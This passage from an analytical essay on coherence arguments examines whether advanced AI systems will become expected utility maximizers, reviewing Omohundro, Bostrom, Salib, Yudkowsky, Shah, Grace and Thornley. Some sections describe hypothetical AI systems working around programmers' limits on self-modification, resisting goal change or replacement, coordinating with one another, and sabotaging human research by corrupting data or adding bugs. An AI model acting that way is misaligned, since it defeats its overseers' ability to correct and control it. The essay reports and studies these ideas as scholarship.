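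Omohundro's statements of the conclusion vary in strength. In the 2008 talk, he says a system will have an incentive to remove all its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". A little later, he proceeds "on the assumption that all AIs want to be rational". In the version of his 2008 paper's abstract posted by Self-Aware Systems (2007), he writes that systems will strive to "approximate" rational economic behaviour. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) expects a sufficiently powerful system to come close to the best behaviour possible with its resources.

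Omohundro's argument supports only the weaker versions of the claim. It relies on flaws wasting resources, so it gives a system no reason to make a repair that would use more resources than it saves.

### Finding the flaws

To remove a vulnerability before it causes harm, the system first has to find it. A system that compares cities in pairs has three preferences to check among three cities, but 499,500 among a thousand. If it also has preferences between gambles, there are infinitely many comparisons to check.

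An agent with a utility function gives each of the thousand places a number and always prefers the higher number, so its preferences can't contain a cycle. This is a good reason to adopt a utility function, even for a system that can't find its flaws one by one. But if the system's present preferences contain cycles, no set of numbers will match them all, so adopting a utility function would change some of those preferences without the system having examined them.

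Looking for flaws also takes resources. Omohundro's rule for dividing up resources is the resource balance principle. A body should give more space to the heart only as long as this does more good than giving the space to the lungs. Similarly, a system should spend computing time on its flaws only as long as that time would not do more good elsewhere. Suppose a flaw would waste ten hours of computing in a situation that has a 1% chance of ever arising. Removing it saves six minutes on average, so the system should not spend an hour finding it.

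The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a related point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). In formal models, information is worth nothing to an agent that knows the information will never affect its decisions. In this sense, the system gains nothing by discovering a cycle in its preferences among three cities it will never visit.

Bales argues that immunity to purely hypothetical exploitation has no benefits. If a system has exploitable preferences about a rare mineral, for example, they will harm it only if someone knows about them, wants to exploit them and can get the mineral. Instead of removing these preferences, the system might do better to learn to reason about financial markets, where others could take its money even if its preferences were consistent.

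Because fixing flaws takes resources, self-improvement is more like evolution than it would otherwise be. A self-improving system could foresee the bumper, while a species of birds would adapt to it only after many males had wasted their days. But a system that weighs the benefits of a fix against the resources it takes will also leave flaws that do little harm or are unlikely to matter, much as evolution does. Someone using Omohundro's argument to forecast would therefore have to estimate how much a system is likely to lose from each kind of violation, and could not predict that all of them will disappear.

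### Changing one preference and keeping the rest

Omohundro expected programmers to have little success preventing self-modification. They might block a system's access to its machine code, or give it something like a revulsion to changing itself. A powerful system would treat either restriction as a problem to solve. It might build another program to do the forbidden computations, or add a layer of software on top of the old one and make its changes there.

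That assumes the system knows what to change once it has access. If a system used Buchak's formula, somebody could find r(p) = p² in the code and edit it. A neural network has no separate line of code for each preference. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called parameters, which training has adjusted together. The law professor Peter Salib wrote in 2024 that nobody knew how to read a network's goals from these parameters. A network that inspected itself would face the same difficulty, and if it retrained itself to remove a cycle in its preferences, the training might alter other preferences it wanted to keep.

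Omohundro recognized that a system's goals might at first be implicit in an algorithm. He argued that the system would want to state them explicitly so that its future versions would keep serving its present goals when they modify themselves too. Omohundro (2008) therefore predicts that self-improving systems will represent their goals as utility functions, which is a stronger claim than that they will behave as if they maximized one.

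A system that writes down its goals as a utility function risks leaving some out. Suppose a system plays chess and checkers and also tends to let beginners enjoy their games. It writes a utility function that counts wins at both games but omits the beginners' enjoyment. A maximizer with this function would ruin any number of beginners' games for the slightest increase in its expected wins, which the original system, with its vaguer habits, would not have done. If the system knows that it understands its own goals poorly, it has a good reason to put off adopting a utility function.

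### A successor that disagrees

Even a system that could find a cycle in its preferences and edit it precisely might not want to. Bales considers an AI system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing its successor's training. A successor with transitive preferences must lack one of these. If it instead prefers A to C, it will pay to swap C for A. The present system prefers C to A, so it would see the successor as paying for a worse outcome.

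The same thing happens with Omohundro's three cities, where each way of breaking the cycle gives the system a different successor.

| Preference it reverses | Successor's ranking, best first | Where the successor settles | Where the present system would rather be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto over Berkeley | Berkeley, San Francisco, Palo Alto | Berkeley | Palo Alto |
| Berkeley over San Francisco | San Francisco, Palo Alto, Berkeley | San Francisco | Berkeley |
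| San Francisco over Palo Alto | Palo Alto, Berkeley, San Francisco | Palo Alto | San Francisco |

Suppose the system is in Palo Alto and builds the first successor. The successor burns petrol to get to Berkeley, but the present system would prefer that it stay in Palo Alto and save the petrol.

Bales assumes here that the system cares about outcomes regardless of who they happen to. If it cares only about its own location and doesn't regard the successor as itself, it has no objection to the successor's trip.

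The objection shows that the repair has a drawback, but not that the drawback outweighs the benefit. Wherever a successor settled, the present system would rather be in one of the other cities, so this preference can't rule out any particular successor. If the system rejects them all, it keeps its preferences and may go on driving in circles. If it would rather be in Berkeley with a full tank than in any of the three cities with an empty one, it should prefer the first successor to driving until the petrol runs out. If it expects to make only one unnecessary trip in its life, it may reasonably keep its circular preferences.

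Omohundro's own account of goals strengthens Bales's objection. He argues that systems will protect their utility functions from change, because a successor with different goals would work against the present ones. A system with cyclic preferences has the same reason to resist changes to its preferences, but it can become consistent only by changing one of them.

Omohundro discusses some exceptions. A system might delete part of its utility function if that part takes up too much storage and the system never expects to use it. It might also adopt a desire to retaliate, even at great loss to itself, in order to deter attackers (an idea he credits to Carl Shulman). By 2013 he had added systems that change their goals under pressure, such as a very poor system that accepts payment to promote a marketer's products, or a defeated military system that gives up some of its goals to avoid destruction.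 These systems give up part of what they want because keeping all of it would leave them worse off. A system whose circular preferences waste its resources could reason in the same way.

The system might also find on reflection that it never really had one of the three preferences, as Savage did when he noticed a cycle in his own. It would then lose nothing by removing that preference, but reflection would already have corrected it, and the edit would only record the correction.

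### Stopping the loss without becoming a maximizer

A system can stop losing resources without satisfying the axioms. For example, the driver could adopt a rule against returning to any city it has left. It would then go from Palo Alto to San Francisco to Berkeley and stay there, even though it still preferred Palo Alto.

Buchak's agent is an even clearer case. It would pay to avoid being offered a trade of its $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000, because it knows it would accept. Suppose it could edit its code before the draw.

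If the system replaces r(p) = p² with r(p) = p and keeps its utilities, it becomes an expected utility maximizer. It will still accept the swap, because a 10/11 chance of a prize with a utility of 2 has an expected utility of about 1.82. So this edit gains it nothing by its present standards. If it instead adds a line of code that makes it refuse the offer, it keeps both the $500,000 and its attitude to risk.

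In reply to the idea that agents can bind themselves to their plans, Gustafsson argued that someone could charge them too much for the means to do so. An outsider can't easily do this to a system that edits its own code. Self-modification could therefore make some violations of the axioms less harmful to the system, because it gives the system an easy way to keep to its plans.

### Bostrom's qualifications

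Bostrom accepts Omohundro's underlying idea in a version he calls the instrumental convergence thesis. According to this thesis, sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these help achieve almost any final goal. He says his treatment differs from Omohundro's in some substantial ways, and he avoids Omohundro's term "drives" for these tendencies.

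The word "drive" suggests an urge that an agent can sometimes resist through willpower. Bostrom points out that nobody would say people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, though most have good reasons to do it. A taxpayer who learns that she is exempt stops filling them in. Similarly, if a system removes violations of the expected utility axioms only because doing so is useful, it will stop when that no longer helps, since it has no general urge towards consistency.

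Bostrom's notes also describe agents with a reason not to develop their abilities. The sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently. It then has less need to process information, and it digests part of its own brain. Bostrom lists four reasons why a superintelligence without rivals might not develop some technology: it may have no use for the technology, development may take too many resources or conflict with its final values, or the technology may threaten its internal stability. All four could apply to self-modification.

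Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, find the earlier arguments about drives intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical". They offer a formal treatment of why systems would seek resources, which corresponds to Omohundro's first step. A system could seek resources and still have a few cycles in its preferences, so support for that step adds little support for the third.

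### Salib's case against self-improvement

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Salib argues that AI systems capable of improving themselves would mostly have good reasons not to. He uses words like "want" and "fear" as metaphors for how a goal-seeking system would act. Like Omohundro, he assumes that a change that subtly alters a system's goals is a disaster by the system's present standards. Omohundro concluded that systems would study themselves closely and deliberate before each change, but Salib thinks that, for systems like today's, deliberation won't be enough for some time.

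The main reason is that training doesn't reliably produce the goal that the trainer rewards. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI system for opening chests in a virtual world. Each chest took one key, and there were always more chests than keys. When they moved the system to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. It had apparently learned to value the keys as well as the chests.

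Suppose developers reward a system for making paper clips, and it comes to care about bending metal into the right shape. If it trained a more capable successor with exactly the same reward, the successor would discover that casting clips is faster and come to care about casting. The successor would make more paper clips, but it would take metal that the first system wants to bend. If the first system anticipates this, it should decline to build the successor. Copying the reward wouldn't help, because the first system's own goal was never the same as its reward.

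Salib argues that whether a real system would decline to improve itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: seeing the danger, improving itself, and making sure that an improved version keeps its goals. He expects them to arrive in that order, from easiest to hardest, because most people can understand the danger, few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody has solved the third problem. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way", until the systems learn to preserve their goals.

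A system might still improve itself because it expected others to do so first, as in an arms race. Salib thinks AI systems could avoid such a race more easily than people can. They might show one another their code or, if they are copies, predict one another's behavior, and there may be very few of them at first. They might also sabotage people's research by corrupting data or adding bugs.

Salib's argument is weaker for improvements that leave a system's goals alone, such as running on faster hardware or making more copies. He answers that copies may compete with the original, since training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. He also argues that a system might have to build a chip factory to improve its hardware, which people would probably notice, and that a mind running much faster might develop new priorities. But a system could delete each copy after it finished a task,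 and it could rent computers that already exist. These gains might also help it work out how to make riskier changes safely.

Not improving itself can also be dangerous for a system, since, as Salib himself notes, people tend to stop running obsolete models. A system that expects to be replaced by one with quite different goals may do better to build a successor that has a 60% chance of sharing its goals, even though it would never take that risk if it could otherwise carry on undisturbed.

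The forecast about expected utility depends heavily on how a system would have to repair its preferences. Removing one preference cycle needn't make the system more capable, and if it could do so with a small edit and check the result, Salib's problem would pose little risk to it. If it can change its preferences only by retraining, even this repair puts its other goals at risk, and it may prefer to keep the cycle. Systems that paused self-improvement, as Salib predicts, would also keep most of the violations they had at that point.

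### AI systems that help to build AI systems

Developers now routinely use AI systems to write and test code, including code for training new AI systems. Bales doubts that systems will modify themselves to avoid exploitation, but in 2023 thought it likely that AI would help improve AI, perhaps by generating training data or discovering better training algorithms.

Salib similarly excludes tools from his argument, though he considers them a serious danger. By tools he means systems that people use to improve AI but that have no model of their own goals. When an engineer asks a model for a faster training program and the model writes one, the engineer has decided what counts as an improvement. The model has not looked for inconsistencies in its own preferences, and its work may have no effect on them. Rapid progress of this kind neither confirms Omohundro's third step nor refutes Salib, whose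 predicted plateau depends on the systems having some influence over whether they are improved.

To test the third step, researchers would need a system whose violations they had already measured, including some that make it lose something it pursues and some that don't. They would let it choose changes to its own code or training, tell it nothing about consistency, and then measure its preferences again. If such losses lead a system to correct itself, it should remove more of the violations that cause them than of the harmless ones. If it left even the harmful violations alone, the researchers would want to know whether it had failed to find them, could not change them safely, or had kept them because it still wanted what they led it to choose.

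## The coherence argument about advanced AI and its critics, 2015 to 2023

Omohundro expected AI systems to find and repair their own violations of the axioms. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that anything that improves a system can repair them. In *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, written for Arbital, a website that explained technical subjects, he notes that programmers would rather not have their AI spend money on circular taxi rides, and that training would tend to reward a system for giving up such rides.

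Yudkowsky describes the loss from violations in terms of dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy does better in some respect the agent cares about and no worse in any other. The car buyer who pays $3 to end up with the hatchback she already had follows a dominated strategy, since she could have kept both the car and the money. Yudkowsky argues that agents follow dominated strategies unless we can describe them as maximizing expected utility. Strong enough optimization removes such strategies, so he expects highly capable AI systems to look like expected utility maximizers to us.

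### A hospital budget

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, which he wrote for the same site in 2017, includes the example of a hospital administrator called Robert, who has $100 million to spend and cares only about how many lives he saves.

Suppose someone pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one child, and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people. They act as if a life is worth at least $1 million in the first decision but less than about $33,000 in the second, so no single price fits both. Buying the machine instead of the transplant would save two more people and leave $900,000 to save others.

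The same is true of his whole budget. If no single price per life fits all his decisions, he could save more people by spending the same money differently, except in some cases where an option costs more than he has left. So if he saves as many people as he can, he spends as if a life had a fixed price, even if he would be ashamed to state it.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that Robert needn't have any number in mind and that several prices may fit his decisions equally well. He also acknowledges that the example assumes Robert aims to save as many people as possible. Without that aim, there would be nothing wrong with buying the transplant and refusing the machine.

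The example involves no uncertainty, so it doesn't support the independence axiom. To support that axiom, Yudkowsky uses a version of Allais's choices in which someone pays a penny to throw a switch and another penny to throw it back. Like the simple pumps, this one works only on people who don't look ahead. He says the real argument is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, and that he doesn't know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration. In a footnote, he describes his examples as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist.

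### Mistakes that people could predict

Yudkowsky doesn't expect any real system to be perfectly coherent, because the calculations would take too long. Suppose someone asks a capable agent how likely a mathematical claim is to be true, and it answers 60%. She then asks how likely it is that the claim and a certain lemma are both true. The lemma suggests a proof of the claim, so the agent answers 70%. Two claims can't be more likely to both be true than either is alone, so the agent's answers conflict, even though it learned nothing new about the world between them.

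He therefore states the claim in terms of what an observer can predict. According to Arbital, people won't be able to predict any specific, large violation by a sufficiently optimized agent. If we can work out that the agent will make a certain mistake, the agent can work it out too, and a mistake serious enough for us to care about is also serious enough for the agent to correct.

A club chess player may be sure that the world champion will make some mistakes this year, but she can't say which moves they will be, because he would probably see any mistake that she could foresee.

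This claim is more modest than the claim that advanced AI systems will satisfy the axioms, and it is easier to defend. But the club player would be wrong to infer that the champion plays perfectly. If she treats him as perfect, she will correctly predict that he would beat her, but she will overestimate how well he would do against a good chess program. Yudkowsky acknowledges that his argument takes a similar step: because we can't predict an agent's specific violations, we reason about it as if it had none. He had not found a case where this step fails, but he counts it as a possible weakness.

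He also lists several ways an advanced system might be an exception to the argument. Some violations might do it no harm. The process that made it capable might overlook some kinds of violation, and so might the system itself. Developers might get a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on a lot of computing power and preventing it from modifying itself. There might also be something better than expected utility theory that nobody has found yet. Elsewhere on the site, he gave a 75% probability that an AI system powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival will have been through strong and general optimization.

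### Yudkowsky and Ngo on effective plans

In late 2021 Yudkowsky discussed these ideas in a series of written conversations with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He treated expected utility as a deep regularity in effective planning. He argued that engineers can't avoid the dangers of maximizers by building a system that is good at getting results but contains no utilities, because whatever makes it effective will give its plans the same structure.

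He thought people often missed this because they looked up a single theorem and found an assumption in it to reject. He suggested that they instead take a few dozen examples of agents whose choices supposedly don't fit expected utility and work out how to get money from each one. Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted in advance.

Some of these exercises have no solution, as with Machina's agent or the one that always minimizes the chance of the worst outcome.

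Yudkowsky's claim is also more convincing about plans than about the agents that make them. A good plan for building a bridge cheaply won't involve buying steel, selling it at a loss and buying it back. But the planner may have no settled view on whether the town needs the bridge more than it needs a clinic. Expected utility theory requires her to prefer one or be exactly indifferent, and a good plan for the bridge is no evidence that she meets this requirement.

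### Shah's objection that any behaviour maximizes something

In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that every possible course of behaviour maximizes some utility function. To construct one, we give the agent a point each time it does what it would in fact do:

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent then earns a point at every step. No other behaviour could earn more, so the agent maximizes its total.

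This works even for the car buyer who pays to trade in a circle. Suppose the dealer offers her up to three trades at $1 each and leaves if she refuses one. She would accept all three.

| What she does | What she has at the end | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts all three offers | Hatchback, $3 less | 3 |
| Accepts two offers and refuses the last | Saloon, $2 less | 2 |
| Accepts one offer and refuses the next | Van, $1 less | 1 |
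| Refuses at once | Hatchback, no money spent | 0 |

Under this utility function, she does best by paying $3 to end up with the car she already had. She values the series of swaps more than the $3, so we can't call the money a loss.

Shah's examples include a robot that only twitches. It maximizes a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches, and nobody can exploit it, but it pursues no goal in any ordinary sense. We therefore can't tell whether an AI system will seek power just from knowing that it maximizes some utility function.

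The representation theorem remains true, but it supports much weaker conclusions when we only observe what an agent does. Shah points out that most of the axioms concern gambles, so the axioms together would require little more than transitive preferences in a world where the agent knew exactly what each action would lead to. He thinks any good argument that AI is dangerous should apply in such a world too, and that it would be very surprising if transitivity alone could support one. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) lists the same problem among the standard difficulties with expected utility, which can describe any behaviour if we apply it to histories of actions.

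Shah thought people might well build AI systems that pursue goals, and he didn't conclude that AI systems will be harmless. But he thought the reasons to expect goal-directed systems come from facts about people and how they build AI, not from the axioms.

Ronny Fernandez replies in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* that we should ask when it is a good idea to model something as an expected utility maximizer. He accepts that every object perfectly maximizes a function that assigns 1 to whatever the object causes and 0 to everything else. But writing down this function for a twitching robot requires already knowing how it will twitch, so the function doesn't help predict what the robot will do. Fernandez argues that when it is a good idea to model an agent as a maximizer, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to the person using the model.

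That reconnects utility functions to goals, but a forecaster would still need a reason to expect that we can usefully model advanced AI systems this way.

### Utilities that depend only on outcomes

A natural reply to Shah is that nobody meant utility functions like the one in the table. Suppose the car buyer's utility can depend only on which car and how much money she ends up with, and that more money is always better. Then no utility function ranks the hatchback with $3 less above the hatchback with no money spent, so the theory again rules out paying to go in a circle.

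The reply assumes that she cares about how things turn out and wants resources, either for themselves or for what she can do with them. Robert's case contains the same assumption, since Yudkowsky stipulates that he wants to save lives and has a limited budget. But a system that cares about outcomes and wants resources already has much of what makes people worry about expected utility maximizers. Someone who assumes these traits can't claim to have derived them from the axioms.

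In 2019 Ngo examined what utilities could depend on and found problems with both obvious answers. If they depend only on the state of the world at a given moment, many ordinary preferences violate the axioms. For example, a man who wants to keep his promises cares about what he said last week as well as how things are now. If utilities can depend on the whole history of the world, no behaviour violates the axioms. A forecaster needs something in between, and the axioms don't specify what.

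A commenter on Shah's essay illustrated the problem with a class of teenagers playing a stock-market game. None of them cares about winning, but they enjoy making share prices hit their favourite silly numbers, so they pass up easy profits. Another commenter answered that these players would soon run out of play money, and that anyone who traded for profit would come to dominate the market. Prices might then become consistent even though most of the class didn't care about consistency, but only if somebody wanted to make money.

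Yudkowsky has also answered Shah directly. He argues that almost any training that grades a system on later results will penalize it for going in circles, so training is very unlikely to produce a system that values circles for their own sake. This reasonable argument fills the gap Shah identified with a claim about how developers train AI systems, the kind of support Shah said the forecast would need.

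### Grace's pressure towards coherence

In 2021 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts defended a weaker conclusion in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She accepts that coherence is compatible with any behaviour, but argues that if an agent has preferences to begin with, violations of coherence put pressure on it to become more coherent, and that it will generally become more goal-directed as it does.

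In one of her examples, a creature has no settled view about whether to trade anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one. If it buys a red ball for fifteen blue balls and later sells it for ten, it has wasted five. Grace expects such a creature to settle on valuing a red ball at about twelve blue ones. She thinks it much less likely that the creature would become coherent by coming to value the exact sequence of trades it has already made, or by losing interest in balls and wanting to ride a dolphin. Once it has settled on a value, the creature pursues balls much as before but wastes fewer of them. Grace compares the waste to that of a company that keeps switching between chief executives who disagree about everything.

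Grace has a good answer to the example of the twitching robot. Shah showed that a coherent agent could behave like that, but Grace argues that an agent with ordinary preferences is unlikely to end up that way by removing its inconsistencies.

Pressure toward coherence may still fail to change an agent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists roughly what has to be true before an agent will reform itself.

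- It can detect the violation, which may be hard if this depends on how all its preferences fit together.
- The realistic chance of a loss is large enough to make the problem a priority.
- The possibility of loss motivates it to become coherent.
- It is able to change its own preferences.

The third condition is easy to take for granted. After paying for three swaps, the car buyer might reason that each swap was worth making, so the whole series was too, and losing $3 this way was therefore good. She can draw the usual lesson only if she trusts her preference for more money over her preferences between cars.

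Grace doesn't estimate how strong the pressure is, and she allows that it may often be too weak to matter. In the ball example, it would depend on how often the creature encounters both exchange rates, how much it minds losing five blue balls, and how hard it finds settling on a single rate. A trading program that made this mistake a thousand times a day would be under far more pressure than one that made it once a year.

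If a system can't change its own preferences, the pressure toward coherence has to act through its developers. They may remove violations that cost them money or annoy their customers and leave others alone. As Grace notes, they would mainly be trying to give the system the preferences they want it to have, so it would become only as coherent as their own wishes.

### Thornley on the missing theorem

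Shah and Grace mostly accepted that there were theorems behind the argument. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, denied this in a post called *There are no coherence theorems*. He defines a coherence theorem as a proof that agents are liable to follow dominated strategies unless we can represent them as maximizing expected utility. He examined the results that writers on AI had cited and found that none proves this.

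| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, Savage's theorem and the similar Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Agents whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility | Any connection with dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | Agents whose degrees of belief violate the rules of probability can be led into bets that lose money whatever happens | Any constraint on preferences |
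| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Any constraint on preferences, or connection with dominated strategies |
| The complete class theorem | An agent with complete and transitive preferences follows a dominated policy unless it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities | A reason for preferences to be complete and transitive |

The complete class theorem, Yudkowsky's "real argument", comes closest. Suppose a doctor has a policy that specifies which treatment she will prescribe for each possible test result. One policy dominates another if it does better for patients with some illnesses and no worse for patients with the others. By the theorem, either some other policy dominates hers, or hers maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the illnesses. The theorem doesn't require these probabilities to be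 given in advance, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does.

But to compare policies this way, the doctor must be able to judge, for any two results of treatment, that one is better or that they are equally good. This requirement is the completeness axiom. Every expected utility maximizer satisfies it, so a proof that agents must be maximizers can't simply assume it.

Thornley also examines Omohundro's claim to have shown that an agent without vulnerabilities must maximize expected utility. He finds that Omohundro overlooks completeness and continuity, and so treats preferences without cycles as if they ranked every option.

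Money-pump arguments connect violations of the axioms with losses, but Thornley observes that they aren't theorems, because they depend on substantial assumptions about how agents choose. Gustafsson's argument for full independence relies on completeness, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that his arguments for transitivity and continuity do too. His case for these axioms therefore depends heavily on his money-pump argument for completeness.

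### The pump for incomplete preferences

Suppose the director of a foundation has to choose between programme A, which teaches 100 people to read, and programme B, which helps 100 people reach the age of sixty. She doesn't prefer either, and she still has no preference if A teaches 101 people. She is therefore not indifferent between the original programmes, because if she were, teaching one more person to read would make her prefer A. Thornley calls this kind of lack of preference a preferential gap, and it violates completeness.

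A slightly worse version of A, called A−, teaches only 99 people to read. The director prefers A to A− but has no preference between A− and B. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the following pump in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it in his book.

1. The director has A, and someone offers to swap it for B. She doesn't prefer A to B, so she may accept.
2. Someone then offers to swap B for A−. She doesn't prefer B to A−, so she may accept this too.

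She now has A−, though she could have kept A, and this can happen even if she knew about both offers from the start.

The director's preferences allow this loss but don't require it, since she could refuse either swap without going against any of them. The car buyer, by contrast, wanted each swap. If the director tossed a fair coin over each offer, she would end up with A− one time in four.

Thornley shows that the agent can reduce this to zero by never taking an option worse than one she has already turned down. After swapping A for B, she has turned down A, so she refuses A−, which is worse than A, and keeps B.

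The rule would harm her if it sometimes made her choose an option she liked less. Suppose it did. She has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. She prefers B to C, but the rule forbids B because B is worse than A. By transitivity, C is also worse than A, so she gave up A for two worse options. She would not have done this if she had foreseen them, so the case never arises for an agent that foresees its options and has transitive strict preferences. An agent that can't foresee its options may lose out, but we can then attribute the loss to its ignorance rather than its preferences.

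McClennen's resolute car buyer had to refuse a van that she still preferred to her hatchback. The director only has to choose a particular way when her preferences leave the choice open. A philosopher could still object that the director's preferences alone allow her to give something up for nothing. For a forecast, though, it is enough that an agent can avoid that loss while keeping the gaps in its preferences.

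### What the rule asks of an agent

The director has to apply the rule to the combined results of her decisions. Suppose she has separate budgets for Monday and Tuesday. On Monday she could teach 101 people to read, but she helps 100 people reach sixty. On Tuesday she could help 101 people reach sixty, but she teaches 100 people to read. Each choice seems acceptable on its own, but together they teach 100 people to read and help 100 reach sixty, when the options she turned down would have taught 101 and helped 101.

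To avoid this, she has to remember on Tuesday what she did on Monday and add up the results. If she does so over many small decisions, she will come to resemble Robert, whose spending fits a single price per life. An observer could then find a rate at which she seems to exchange literacy for longer lives. So Yudkowsky's budget argument still has some force against agents with incomplete preferences. But the director's preferences don't determine the rate. With the same preferences and a different first decision, she might have ended up with quite a different rate, and an observer who knew all her preferences could not have predicted it.

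Zhi-Xuan and colleagues credit a 2023 paper by Petersen with formalising this defence. He proposes a rule for choosing over time that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

Incomplete preferences cause a different problem when gambles are involved. For example, someone may have no fixed rate of exchange between apples and oranges, but never value one fruit at more than four of the other. She can take a basket of nine apples and nine oranges, or toss a coin to win either 20 apples or 20 oranges. The toss gives her ten of each on average, so it beats the basket at every rate she might use. On the usual way of extending expected utility to incomplete preferences, she therefore prefers the toss, even though she prefers neither prize to the basket. At some of her rates 20 apples are worth less than the basket, and at others 20 oranges are.

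*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) contains a general proof that such cases are hard to avoid. Negative dominance is the principle that someone who prefers one gamble to another should prefer at least one possible prize of the first to some possible prize of the second. If preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options, this principle conflicts with the independence axiom. An agent with such preferences therefore has to give up one of the two, which is awkward for anyone who wants to drop completeness but keep independence. Violating negative dominance is not a sure loss, however, and the fruit lover would get more fruit on average by choosing the toss.

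### Shah's reply to Thornley

In the comments on Thornley's post, Shah called the claim that there are no coherence theorems wrong, and offered a small theorem as a counterexample. Suppose an agent has a price it would pay to move from any situation to any other, with a negative price meaning that it would have to be paid to move. Suppose also that nobody can profit by taking it through a series of moves that ends where it started. If the agent would pay to go from X to Y and from Y to Z, it must then demand payment to go from Z back to X, because otherwise someone could profit by taking it through all three moves.

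Thornley agreed that this is a theorem, but it only rules out preference cycles, and an agent without cycles may still not maximize expected utility. As Shah acknowledged, the theorem also assumes from the start that there are no gaps in the agent's preferences, because it gives the agent a price for every move.

By the end of their exchange, Shah and Thornley agreed on most of the facts. Shah thought that people describing a theorem in plain English can reasonably leave out some of its assumptions. He regarded the point about completeness as another form of his 2018 claim that no coherence argument shows that an agent must have preferences at all. Thornley replied that completeness is easy to overlook, and that without it the premise people had been relying on is false.

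Leaving out this assumption matters because someone who believes that a theorem forbids gaps will see no point in asking whether developers could build capable AI systems that have them.

### The versions that survive

The complete class theorem supports the claim that if a system cares about outcomes and has complete and transitive preferences over them, it will either act as if it maximizes expected utility or follow a policy that it could improve on by its own standards. Anyone who relies on this claim has to explain why a capable AI system would have such preferences. No theorem establishes the stronger claim that capable AI systems must maximize expected utility or else waste resources.

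Neither Shah nor Thornley refutes Yudkowsky's claim that people won't be able to predict mistakes that leave an advanced system worse off, since neither describes a highly optimized system that makes one. But Yudkowsky's exceptions include violations that do the agent no harm, and preferential gaps look like an example if the agent follows Thornley's rule. We might be able to predict such gaps in an advanced AI system, and the system would have no reason to remove them. Yudkowsky's claim could then be true of systems that don't maximize expected utility.

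Grace's claim also holds, because it requires only that a system have some preferences and some chance of losing what it wants. The pressure could be strong for violations that regularly waste money or computing time, and negligible for Allais's choices or a missing preference between two programmes that the system will never have to compare. The effect on a particular AI system will depend largely on which losses the developers notice and what they train the system to avoid.

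## Whether selection and training produce expected utility maximizers

Developers drop AI systems that perform badly, whether or not those systems examine their own preferences. Bales's premise of Avoidance, that artificial general intelligences will not be exploitable, relies on this selection and on the work that people and AI systems will put into making AI competent. If being exploitable makes a system less capable, both should make exploitable systems rare.

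Bales accepts that the effort would make systems less exploitable, but doubts that it would make them immune, because he thinks immunity is less valuable and harder to achieve than it seems.

### What immunity is worth

A money pump harms a system only if someone is able and willing to use it, as in Bales's example of the rare mineral. He adds that people who exploit others rarely use money pumps. A fraudster, for example, lies about what he is selling, which works even on an agent that satisfies every axiom. A developer worried about losses would probably start by teaching the system to spot lies.

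Satisfying the axioms also takes computing time, and effort that developers could spend on other abilities. Bales suggests that satisfying them may get harder as systems become more intelligent. A system that notices more features of the world has more preferences that can conflict, and the conflicts are harder to find.

He also points to company boards. Suppose three directors rank three sites for a factory from best to worst. The first ranks them York, Leeds, Hull; the second Leeds, Hull, York; and the third Hull, York, Leeds. The board then prefers Leeds to Hull, Hull to York and York to Leeds, each by two votes to one. Its preferences are cyclic even though each director's are transitive.

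Firms compete fiercely, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Bales infers that the cycles do little harm or that voting has benefits that outweigh the harm. Boards can also avoid the harm by not reopening decisions, much as Omohundro's driver could refuse to return to a city it had left. But the boards' use of majority voting is weak evidence about AI, because companies differ in so many other ways that competition may hardly affect how their boards vote.

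Bales ends with the weaker premise that the development of advanced AI will push systems towards being unexploitable, mostly in situations they are likely to meet, and especially where exploitation is a serious risk. Even the stronger premise would not have supported continuity, because no money pump exploits agents who violate it. The weaker premise still depends on selection pushing towards expected utility, and economists and biologists have studied whether it does.

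### Betting and markets

In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that markets keep the firms that make profits, whatever reasoning produced the profits. Friedman wrote in 1953 that this kind of natural selection helps justify assuming that firms maximize their returns. Alchian had been more careful, recognizing that selection is limited to the competitors that exist. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reports that he compared business to a race in which "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf".

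Selection may also reward something other than coherence. Suppose several bettors start with £100 each. In every round they can stake any share of their money on an even-odds bet that wins with probability 0.6.

A bettor whose utility equals his wealth stakes everything in every round, because each pound staked returns £1.20 on average. After ten rounds he has £102,400 if he has won them all and nothing otherwise. His chance of winning them all is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. His average wealth of £619 comes entirely from that small chance, and if he plays for long enough he is almost certain to be ruined.

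A second bettor has logarithmic utility. She chooses the share s that maximizes

0.6 log(1 + s) + 0.4 log(1 − s),

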